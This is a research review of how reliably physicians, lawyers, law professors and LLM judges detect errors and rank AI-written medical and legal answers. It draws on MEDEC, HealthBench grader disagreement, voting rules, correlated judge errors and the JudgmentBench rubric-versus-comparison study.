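| Treatment | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
| Drug therapy | 80% | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Causal organism | 73% | 73% | 43% | 29% |

The "right sentence" columns are the better measure of catch rate, because a doctor who flags a faulty text but points to the wrong sentence hasn't found the error. Weighted by how common each error type is in the full test set, both doctors' catch rates are about 66%. The last row has little effect on these averages, because the full set contains only 18 texts with a wrong organism.

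A grader can also catch most errors by flagging almost everything. OpenAI's o1-preview flagged 95% of the faulty texts, far more than either doctor, but its overall accuracy was only 67.5%, which implies that it also flagged about 62% of the correct texts. By the same calculation, the doctors flagged roughly 20% to 30% of the correct texts, assuming their share of the test set had the usual mix of faulty and correct texts. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, therefore recommend checking whether a grader both flags the faulty version of a note and clears the correct one. On this measure, 13 of the 15 models they tested did worse than random guessing.

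A second reader would probably help. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025), the two doctors both reviewed 242 of the texts and agreed on whether there was an error 69.0% of the time. If each doctor was as accurate on these texts as overall, one was wrong on 20% of them and the other on 28%, but both were wrong on only about 9%. Someone would still have to decide who was right when they disagreed.

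More senior radiologists tended to catch more of the errors in radiology reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a study of Chinese reports, residents caught about 52% of errors and more senior radiologists caught 69% to 94%.

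These overall rates are all well above the one third in the inbox simulation. The errors and texts differed too much for a reliable comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if doctors catch more errors when searching for them than when editing. Even so, the two doctors in the MEDEC test each missed about a third of the errors, although finding them was their only task.

### Omissions and false statements

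A doctor can check a false statement by looking up its source, but to notice an omission, the doctor has to know what should be there or reread the whole record. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) argues that omissions from summaries of long patient records are therefore likely to go undetected, especially as the summary is meant to save doctors from reading the record.

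The available measurements suggest that doctors miss many omissions. In 75 preliminary reviews of AI-written summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found that unaided clinicians caught 50.4% of the omissions. When software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably left out, clinicians themselves caught 60.3%. Including the omissions that the software surfaced, the total was 79.0%, with no increase in review time.

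Estimates of how common omissions are depend heavily on how auditors count them. In three published audits of AI-written clinical notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors, but they made up 23.1% in *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial products. In that audit, changing only the AI reviewers' instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

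False statements are easier to check, but doctors don't always think they matter. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists reviewed reports in which researchers had planted errors, all meant to be clinically significant. The radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they logged to be insignificant, often because an invented extra finding was benign. A grader who takes this view might notice the error but barely lower the score.

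LLM judges detect omissions much less reliably than false statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed, added or altered one fact in clinical notes and tested whether eight judge designs scored the flawed version below the original. Guessing would give 0.5. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Fox and colleagues note that physicians in the inbox simulation caught both kinds of error about equally often, and suggest that the weakness is specific to machines. The simulation is weak evidence for this because it included only two errors of each kind.

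Rewording the judge's instructions did not help much. Having the judge first list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one worked better. The best version flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones.

A rubric criterion such as "tells the parent to seek emergency care" is already a check of this kind, as long as the rubric's author foresees the need for it. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts both understated the urgency, and the HealthBench rubrics usually lowered the score for that. A rubric might therefore have caught these two errors, which were the most dangerous to the patients, but it would probably have missed the misspelled drug name.

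## When physicians disagree about the same answer

In the MEDEC test, researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they could tell which of two disagreeing doctors was right. Most grading has no such check. HealthBench relies only on its physicians' judgments, which conflict in 22.5% of cases.

### Where HealthBench's physicians split

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each of which pairs one answer with one of the 34 shared criteria. Of these cases, 94.1% have exactly two graders, so a disagreement is nearly always between two physicians, with no majority.

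Overall, 77% of the verdicts are "met". Two graders who said "met" that often at random would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the actual disagreement rate of 22.5% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. Ten physicians agreed more closely in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where they judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct. The average kappa between pairs of them was 0.56 to 0.66, depending on which model had written the answers. The questions also differed, but most of HealthBench's shared criteria concern what is appropriate rather than what is true, and physicians may agree less about that.

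To find out where the verdicts vary, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and divided the variance into three parts:

- The physician accounts for 2.4%. This is the effect of some doctors being stricter than others across the board.
- The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others.
- The remaining 81.8% depends on the individual case.

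Unusually strict or lenient graders account for little of the disagreement. Dropping the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explains just 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, much less than it explains of the variation in their verdicts.

The 81.8% of variance that Borgohain and Mariathas treat as noise in the physicians' judgment also includes cases where both physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, because their model has no term for the answer being graded. We can roughly separate the two using the disagreement rate. If two graders split on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is about half of that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. So about 60% of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same answer, and about 20% from differences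 between answers that physicians agree on.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the same doctor can grade the same answer differently on two occasions. HealthBench's data can't show how often this happens, because no physician graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined the same atypical sample repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

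### Missing information and failed predictions

HealthBench's physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare 8,526 cases. Graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases tagged as having no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain (odds ratio 1.01), and 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased something ambiguously (odds ratio 2.55).

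Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe "with my heart tablets" without naming the tablets. A physician who assumes a common drug may accept a general warning, while another may think the answer needed to include a question about which tablets they are. But when the evidence on a treatment is mixed, both physicians can know this and accept an answer describing it as mixed.

Benchmark authors could reduce disagreement only slightly by filling in the missing details, because the uncertainty tags explain just 3.4% of its variation. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the criterion. Vague questions probably get more criteria about asking for context, and physicians disagree more on those.

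Borgohain and Mariathas tried several other ways to predict when physicians would disagree, with little success. The AUC in the table is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Possible predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty of the question | None of 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly |
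| Physician grading within their own specialty | No effect, but the specialties were guesses based on the cases each physician graded |
| HealthBench's theme and category labels | Left the unexplained variance unchanged |
| Value-laden wording in the criterion | Slightly more disagreement |
| Length, wording and number of graders combined | AUC of 0.58 |
| Full text, converted to numbers by a language model | AUC of 0.485 |

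Physicians disagreed more about middling answers than about clearly good or bad ones (AUC of 0.69). However, quality and disagreement were both measured from the same verdicts, so part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. Nobody can yet predict which answers need a second grader.

### How a majority vote discards errors

When graders disagree, benchmark authors usually combine their verdicts by majority vote. This works badly for errors that most graders miss.

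Suppose each grader independently catches an error 30% of the time. Two graders both miss it in 49% of cases, only one catches it in 42%, and both catch it in 9%. So when at least one grader catches the error, the two usually disagree.

With three graders, a majority catches the error only if at least two notice it. The probability of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%, which is lower than the 30% for one grader. If one grader's flag is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%.

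The price is more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and that each grader wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

| Rule | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 30 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 22 | 7 |
| Any one of three | 66 | 128 |

Under the any-flag rule, about two thirds of all flags are false. Under majority vote, most flags are right but 78 errors get through.

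Majority voting helps if each grader catches more than half of the errors. At the MEDEC doctors' rate of about 66%, a majority of three would catch 73%. At the inbox simulation's rate of one third, it would catch 26%.

Catch rates for long chatbot answers may be lower still. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers check answers to patients' questions section by section. At least two people checked each of 1,741 sections. The checkers disagreed on 23% of the sections and agreed on an error in only six sections. Medical experts then reviewed the disputed sections, along with others that GPT-5 had flagged. Measured against the experts' verdicts, an individual checker had caught 21% of the errors.

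That rate may be somewhat too low. The experts saw comments arguing that a section was wrong, which could have swayed them. They could also count faulty citations and missing information, which the first checkers' instructions left out. On the other hand, errors that everyone missed, including GPT-5, usually never reached the experts. The experts weren't a perfect reference either, since two experts reviewing the same section disagreed 19% of the time.

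GPT-5's apparent skill as an error detector depended heavily on the reference used. When only the sections on which all the first checkers agreed were counted, 98% of its flags were false alarms, compared with 10% after the experts' review. A benchmark that keeps only unanimous labels can therefore make a useful detector look unreliable.

Breast cancer screening shows the any-flag trade-off with real outcomes. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. A second radiologist read the scans without knowing the first one's verdict. Adding this reader raised the number of cancers found by 82, from 616 to 698, and the number of false alarms by 530, from 2,312 to 2,842.

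Screening programs can limit false alarms by having readers discuss the scans they disagree on. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, double reading leads to more recalls than single reading if the readers don't meet, and fewer if they do. But two earlier studies found that women whose flagged scans were dismissed at a meeting later had more cancers between screenings than women whom both readers had cleared, so some of the dismissed flags were probably right.

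AI graders could work the same way. If any one of them flagged an answer, someone would look up the disputed fact. This would take more work than counting votes, but most answers wouldn't need it.

### When graders share blind spots

The calculation so far assumes that graders miss errors independently. Suppose instead that half of the errors are fairly visible, so that each grader catches 60% of them, and that nobody catches any of the other half. The average catch rate is still 30%, but the results change:

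| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders both miss the error | 49% | 58% |
| Two graders split | 42% | 24% |
| Majority of three catches it | 22% | 32% |
| Any one of three catches it | 66% | 47% |

The any-flag rule loses much of its advantage, and adding graders could never take it past 50%. The graders also disagree much less, so a researcher who saw only the agreement rate would think grading had improved, even though two graders together now miss more errors.

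Language models share many blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

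Stronger models don't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

A lower threshold for flagging still helps somewhat. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than a quarter of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, while rejecting any comment that at least four models marked invalid caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. If the models had missed errors independently, a majority vote would have caught only about 5%, so the models mostly caught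 the same errors.

Physicians may share blind spots too, since they learn from similar textbooks and guidelines. HealthBench's verdicts can't show how often this happens, because when physicians all miss an error, their verdicts look the same as when they correctly pass an answer.

### Physicians and LLM judges

In OpenAI's validation of HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as the physicians' agreement with one another. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) notes that GPT-4.1 scored above the average physician in five of the seven themes.

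This makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable substitute for one more physician on these criteria, but the model and a physician can both miss the same error. If each independently catches 30% of flawed answers, they both miss 49% and both catch 9%. They therefore agree on 58% of the flawed answers, and in 84% of those agreements both are wrong.

The grading procedure can also produce high agreement. In their small benchmark, Ismail and colleagues report that three LLM judges matched the expert clinician on 92.8% to 94.6% of verdicts. But whenever at least two judges disagreed with the clinician, the clinician reviewed the verdict again. The clinician had the final say, but any change of mind would have raised the agreement. Some changes will have corrected real slips, but others may have been deference to the models.

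An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations to see whether models would notice that something was missing. Two independent clinicians and four LLM judges then graded 50 of the answers. The stricter clinician accepted 52%, the other clinician 70%, and the judges between 66% and 84%. GPT-5.5, one of the judges, passed 17 answers that the stricter clinician failed and failed only one that the same clinician passed.

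Even when all four judges passed an answer, the stricter clinician accepted it only 74% of the time. The two clinicians agreed with each other on 74% of the answers, so it is unclear how many of the disputed passes were mistakes. Many of the cuts had also left a question that a model could still answer.

An LLM judge that matches physicians on one task may not match them on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best LLM judge for each task matched the agreement between physicians on three of five clinical tasks. On the other two, it reached 87% agreement against the physicians' 92%, and 84% against their 95%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges helped little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends validating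 a judge separately for each criterion.

### Mistakes and differences in clinical judgment

If a split verdict often means that one physician noticed an error, publishing only the majority verdict discards useful evidence. Borgohain and Mariathas propose keeping every physician's verdict and reporting scores separately for disputed and undisputed cases. Readers could then distinguish an answer that every physician rejected from one that a minority accepted.

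A physician who disagrees with other graders hasn't necessarily found an error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to mental health messages on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Agreement was still low, with an intraclass correlation between 0.09 and 0.30 depending on the factor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

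In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another asked whether the answer would lead the user to seek help, because a safe but cold reply might end the conversation. The third stressed cultural context and gave high marks for professional boundaries only if the answer reminded the user that they were talking to an AI.

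The third psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 for boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist would defend. Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should keep such differences in the data used to evaluate and train models.

They also argue that better measurement can't resolve these differences, but the boundaries example suggests that it sometimes can. The rubric apparently left open whether an answer had to include an explicit reminder. If someone added a rule about this to the rubric, the psychiatrists could probably apply it consistently, though they might still disagree about whether it was a good rule.

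Physicians also differ on what a good answer should include. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, and a separate group graded the answers against rubrics that experts had written for those cases. The answers met only 34% of the criteria. Busy doctors tend to write short answers, so many of the unmet criteria may be points they would have accepted but didn't think worth mentioning.

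A majority vote hides both kinds of disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority verdict of three human coders than with individual coders. It warns that this higher agreement doesn't mean the labels are more accurate, because the majority may have outvoted a defensible reading.

Keeping the graders' reasons along with their verdicts would help separate mistakes from differences in judgment. If one physician rejects an answer because it gives the prednisolone dose as 5 mg instead of 40 mg, a colleague can look up the dose and settle the matter. If a psychiatrist rejects an answer because it sounds cold and a colleague disagrees, there is nothing to look up, and the benchmark should record both views. HealthBench's "met" and "not met" labels don't distinguish these two situations.

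### Why the true error rate stays unknown

Without a known correct answer, the same verdicts can fit very different error rates. In HealthBench, 23% of verdicts are "not met" and graders disagree on 22.5% of cases. With two graders per case, that means both say "not met" in about 12% of cases and "met" in about 66%.

If physicians never wrongly reject an answer but often miss faults, independently of each other, the figures are consistent with 45% of answers failing their criterion and each physician noticing 51% of those failures. In 11% of all cases, both physicians would then pass an answer that should have failed.

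The same figures also fit if physicians never miss a fault but sometimes object without good reason. In that case, only 10% of the answers are faulty, each physician wrongly rejects 15% of the sound ones, and no faulty answer gets two passes. The verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

With three or more graders per case, statistical methods can estimate each grader's accuracy from the votes alone, but the standard ones assume that graders err independently. Kohli tried such methods on the panel of nine models, and the methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

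## Lawyers scoring and comparing the same legal work

Unlike HealthBench, *JudgmentBench* has an intended order of quality, so the grades can be checked against it. Yang and colleagues, from Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, had 51 practicing lawyers judge three levels of model-written legal work, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes by comparing pairs. The lawyers' pooled choices put the best level above the worst in 29 of 30 tasks, while their average rubric scores did so in 17, close to the roughly 15 expected by chance.

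### Three versions of each assignment

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 assignments that Harvey's lawyers modeled on the work large firms bill for. Sixteen are transactional, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favor, and 14 concern litigation, such as outlining a reply brief. Each task has its own rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, which legal experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) describes the score, which works like HealthBench's.

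Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt defined six dimensions of quality:

- Analytical depth: how far the answer follows up implications and second-order effects.
- Precision: how closely it works with the exact wording of a document.
- Completeness: how many of the relevant points it covers.
- Reasoning clarity: how explicitly it sets out each logical step.
- Judgment: how decisively it commits to conclusions that the material supports.
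- Nuance: how well it handles ambiguity, exceptions and competing interpretations.

For each answer, Yang and colleagues set all six dimensions to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including detailed formatting rules and an instruction to be concise. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level, so the results don't depend on a single draft.

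Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between the two methods. On one task, the lawyer scored an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer with the rubric. On the next, the lawyer saw three such answers in pairs and had to pick a winner from each pair. Lawyers could skip a task outside their field but not a method, and none judged the same task both ways. Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large US firms, and Snorkel recruited the other 40. Their median experience was 10 years. In about 242 hours, they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

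### Why 0.908 and 67% describe the same choices

The win rate, the simpler of the two main measures, is the share of individual judgments in which a lawyer preferred the answer with the higher intended level or scored it higher, with tied scores counting as half. It was 66.9% for comparisons and 54.2% for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes each against about 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

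The other measure pools everyone who judged a task before checking the order. For rubrics, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level. For comparisons, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each level a strength so that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. They then compared the resulting order with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation. For three levels without ties, it simplifies to

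rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 4

A ranking in the intended order scores 1, one with two neighboring levels swapped scores 0.5, and a fully reversed one scores −1. Over the 30 tasks, comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics averaged 0.150.

The gap looks far larger on this measure because pooling the lawyers' judgments magnifies a small advantage in individual accuracy. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method. If each independently picks the better answer 66.9% of the time, a majority of the 17 will pick it 93% of the time. With individual accuracy of 54.2%, the majority will be right about 64% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually gave the right order in 91% of cases, averaged over the three pairs of levels, and the pooled rubric scores did so in 57%.

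Yang and colleagues point out that lawyers who were right only 51% of the time would reach a rank correlation near 1 if there were enough of them and they judged independently. Adding lawyers would improve rubric-based rankings only if the rubric gives better work a higher score on average.

The 0.908 fairly describes what a panel of 17 can do, but it overstates how reliable an individual lawyer is. Individual lawyers went against the intended order in about one choice out of three. When two lawyers compared the same two levels of the same task, they favored the same level only 55.3% of the time. That is almost exactly the 55.7% expected from two independent judges who each choose the intended level 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). The lawyers usually saw different drafts, which accounts for some of the disagreement. Still, a firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two AI tools based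 on one assignment should expect much lower accuracy than the panel's.

### What earned points

Yang and colleagues also compared the lawyers' rubric scores on each positive criterion separately. For each task, they paired every scored answer at one level with every scored answer at another and checked which had earned more points.

| Levels compared | Better level earned more | Same points | Better level earned fewer |
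|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

In about three quarters of the comparisons, the weaker and stronger answers earned the same score, because either both met the criterion or both fell equally short. The remaining comparisons were split almost evenly between the two, so the scores didn't reliably identify the better answer.

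On a rubric with 13 equally weighted positive criteria, an excellent and an intermediate answer would differ on about three, and the excellent answer would lead by only about half a criterion on average. Chance variation in those three can easily reverse a lead that small. Part of the variation arises because most of these comparisons use scores from two different lawyers, who may have read the same criterion differently.

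When presenting the study in June 2026, Yang and colleagues described a BigLaw Bench task that helps explain the ties. The task is to pull out the most important facts from the transcript of a deposition, which is a witness's sworn testimony before trial. Under the rubric, answers earn points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. Two answers could both mention every phrase, and the second could also point out that the witness gave two different dates for the same injury and suggest how to use this at trial. Both would get full marks for content, but most lawyers who read them side by side would presumably choose the second.

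Such criteria can catch a wrong figure, though, and the physicians' rubrics rarely had comparable ones for drug doses. In Harvey's example, an answer must state that a termination fee is $10,000,000, so an answer that says $1,000,000 fails. But an answer that gives the right fee and also explains who would have to pay it, and what would trigger it, gets no extra credit.

Harvey explained the purpose of all 84 items in five of the rubrics. GPT-5.4 sorted the items under the six dimensions, and Yang and colleagues checked its work. Sixty-seven items (80%) fitted a dimension, but most of these were about completeness, so the rubrics covered only a narrow part of what the prompts had varied. Even completeness didn't separate the levels well, probably because Claude mentioned many of the expected points at every level, and many of the points it missed were the same.

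The lawyers' scores in *JudgmentBench* were spread across the full range, so the total scores had not hit a ceiling. This was despite the recent improvement in models' legal work, with Harvey reporting that scores on BigLaw Bench rose from about 60% for models such as GPT-4o to 90% for models such as GPT-5. Individual criteria can still be too easy to be useful, because a point that every version earns doesn't help distinguish between them.

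Better rubrics might also have produced better results. At the June presentation, a listener asked whether the rubrics were just not good enough. Yang and colleagues replied that Harvey's experts had developed them more rigorously than is typical, but accepted that the best possible rubrics still need to be compared with preferences. A criterion such as "identifies the contradiction that matters most to the defense" would reward judgment as well as coverage, but lawyers would probably disagree more about whether an answer met it.

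### Length and appearance

Lawyers may have preferred some answers because they were longer. That preference could be reasonable, because an answer that covers more points and explains each step needs more words. But length can also make an answer look more thorough than it is. Researchers could separate these effects by padding an intermediate answer with repetition until it was as long as the excellent one, then checking whether lawyers still preferred the excellent one.

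The general appearance of the answers could explain many of the lawyers' choices. Yang and colleagues predicted those choices with an AUC of 0.67 using only word count, sentence and word length, two readability formulas, and the numbers of headings and list items. Knowing only which answer was meant to be better would also give an AUC of about 0.67.

A program with no legal knowledge could therefore predict the lawyers' choices about as well as the intended quality levels did. Differences in appearance and quality may overlap, since a more complete answer often looks different too. Salinas (2026) also tested whether answer length could explain law professors' preferences between model answers.

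### Whose idea of quality

The "correct" order in this study is only Claude's interpretation of the words "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". When Yang and colleagues checked it, an attorney with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers, and GPT-5.4 preferred excellent to good answers in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. These results support the order on average, but some "good" drafts were probably better than some "excellent" ones, so even a perfect judge might not reach a win rate of 100%.

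The most experienced lawyers agreed with the intended order least:

| Years of experience | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8 to 11 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12 to 15 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16 to 19 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Only seven lawyers had 20 or more years of experience, and only three had three years or less, so individual tastes could explain much of this. If the pattern is real, senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may have wanted something other than what the prompt called excellent, such as a shorter answer. If they wanted something different, a method that recovers the intended order doesn't necessarily recover quality as the most experienced lawyers see it.

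The original design also changed all six dimensions at once, but real answers rarely differ in quality that way. Yang and colleagues therefore generated answers with mixed profiles, for example excellent on depth but only intermediate on nuance, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs whose average levels were one step apart. The win rate was 58% for comparisons and 45% for rubrics. This 13-point gap did not differ significantly from the gap for neighboring levels in the original design. No lawyers judged the mixed answers, so it remains unclear whether comparisons would keep their advantage with lawyers too.

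### LLM judges and the effect of deductions

Yang and colleagues had eight language models judge the work by both methods, and all eight had a higher win rate with comparisons. The table shows five of them alongside the lawyers.

| Judge | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
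| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude and Gemini recovered the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, but this doesn't make them better judges of legal work. The intended order reflects one language model's standard for an excellent answer, which other language models may share. The two Claude judges belong to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, but Gemini's 82% suggests that this doesn't fully explain the result.

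GPT-5.4-mini's pooled comparisons matched the lawyers' order more closely than those of the larger GPT-5.4, with an average rank correlation of 0.611 against 0.375. But its choices were also the most predictable from surface features, with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5.4. The smaller model may have agreed more with the lawyers partly because it responded to the same outward signs of thoroughness as they did.

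With rubrics, four of the five models in the table favored the weaker answer slightly more often than the stronger one. For GPT-5.4, Yang and colleagues traced the problem to penalties. BigLaw Bench rubrics deduct points for faults such as hallucinations and irrelevant material, and the judge's instructions applied the deduction to every occurrence. The better answers earned more points but also lost more:

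| Intended level | Points earned | Points deducted | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Excellent answers earned 0.9 more points than intermediate ones but lost 1.1 more to deductions. GPT-5.4 gave excellent work a higher average score than intermediate work in 11 of 30 tasks with deductions included, and in 25 without them. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores raised that count only from 17 to 19.

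It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 was wrong to deduct those points, because nobody checked the deductions against the documents. It may have deducted points too readily, which would affect detailed answers more because they contain more claims to penalize. But an answer with more claims can also contain more false ones. If the excellent answers contained more false claims, GPT-5.4 was penalizing real errors, and the study counted this as a failure to recover the intended order. Dropping the deductions brings the scores closer to that order, but it also removes the part of the rubric meant to penalize hallucinations.

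### Depth is not the same as accuracy

The prompts varied depth, judgment and the other four dimensions. Nobody planted a false statement of law, so the study doesn't measure how often either method catches one.

The comparisons probably wouldn't have exposed many such errors. Half of them took less than two minutes, and some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, which the instructions allowed lawyers to skim or search. In two minutes, a lawyer may be able to see which of two memos is more thorough, especially after just reading one of them in the previous pair, but can't look up the cases that both memos cite. An invented court decision could even help an answer win by making its argument look better supported.

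A comparison also produces a winner when both answers are unacceptable. If two memos rely on the same repealed statute, the lawyer still has to choose one, and the recorded preference doesn't show the error unless the lawyer adds an optional comment. Any reward model trained on such preferences has the same problem.

Guha (2026) makes the best case for comparisons. The paper introduces LegalBench2, a benchmark that ranks legal work by the preferences of multiple judges. Guha argues that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. They can reasonably disagree about how hard to push in a negotiation, but not about whether a court decision exists or when a filing is due.

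Nagl prefers rubrics as the default for assessments that someone may need to audit, because a reader can check the standard, how the grader applied it, and the final decision. Yang and colleagues prefer comparisons for ranking, but agree that rubrics are better for explaining why one answer beat another. Benchmark authors could use both methods, with lawyers comparing answers for depth and judgment and a separate check covering citations, deadlines and figures. A failed check would have to count against an answer no matter how many comparisons it had won. Otherwise, a persuasive but inaccurate memo could still outrank an accurate one.

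## Law professors and bar examiners on citations and defensible alternatives

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contracts professors chose between short answers to students' questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred language models' answers to their colleagues' 75.33% of the time. Unlike *JudgmentBench*, the study had no intended order of quality to compare the experts' judgments with, and its methods include no separate check of whether the answers were legally correct.

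### Forty-five seconds per choice

The professors came from 14 US law schools and all taught from the same casebook. They submitted questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers kept 40, divided equally among questions about particular cases or statutes, legal doctrines, hypothetical facts and policy. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook, answered the same questions. Their answers were limited to about the length of the professors'.

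The professors picked the answer in each pair that they would rather give to a student. They made 2,918 choices, including some between two models. Every professor chose the models' answers over colleagues' answers at least 56% of the time.

The instructions mentioned doctrinal accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching, but told the professors to ultimately follow their overall judgment. They also said that a choice had taken about 45 seconds in trials. That is enough time for a contracts professor to spot a misstated rule on counteroffers, and they probably often did, but not to reread a court decision and check whether an answer summarizes it correctly.

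The professors could also flag an answer as so poor that it would hinder learning. The harm rate was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors, with individual professors ranging from 1% to almost 40%. Salinas and colleagues calculated these rates by taking the share of judges who flagged each answer, then averaging those shares across answers. If an answer misstates the law but only one of its ten judges notices and flags it, the answer counts as 10% harmful.

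Salinas and colleagues defend using preferences by arguing that two opposing legal answers can both be good. That is fair for policy questions, but the professors who wrote the questions had labeled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. For those, a second professor could have looked up the law and marked each answer right or wrong. Without that check, the study shows that contracts professors prefer the models' short answers to ones that colleagues wrote in three minutes, but it gives no error rate for either. The harm flags suggest that the models made fewer serious errors, but they cover only errors that a quick reader notices.

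Longer answers won more often, but length and other features of style explained only part of the models' advantage. The rest may come from better content, or from content that is more persuasive without being more accurate. The analysis can't distinguish the two.

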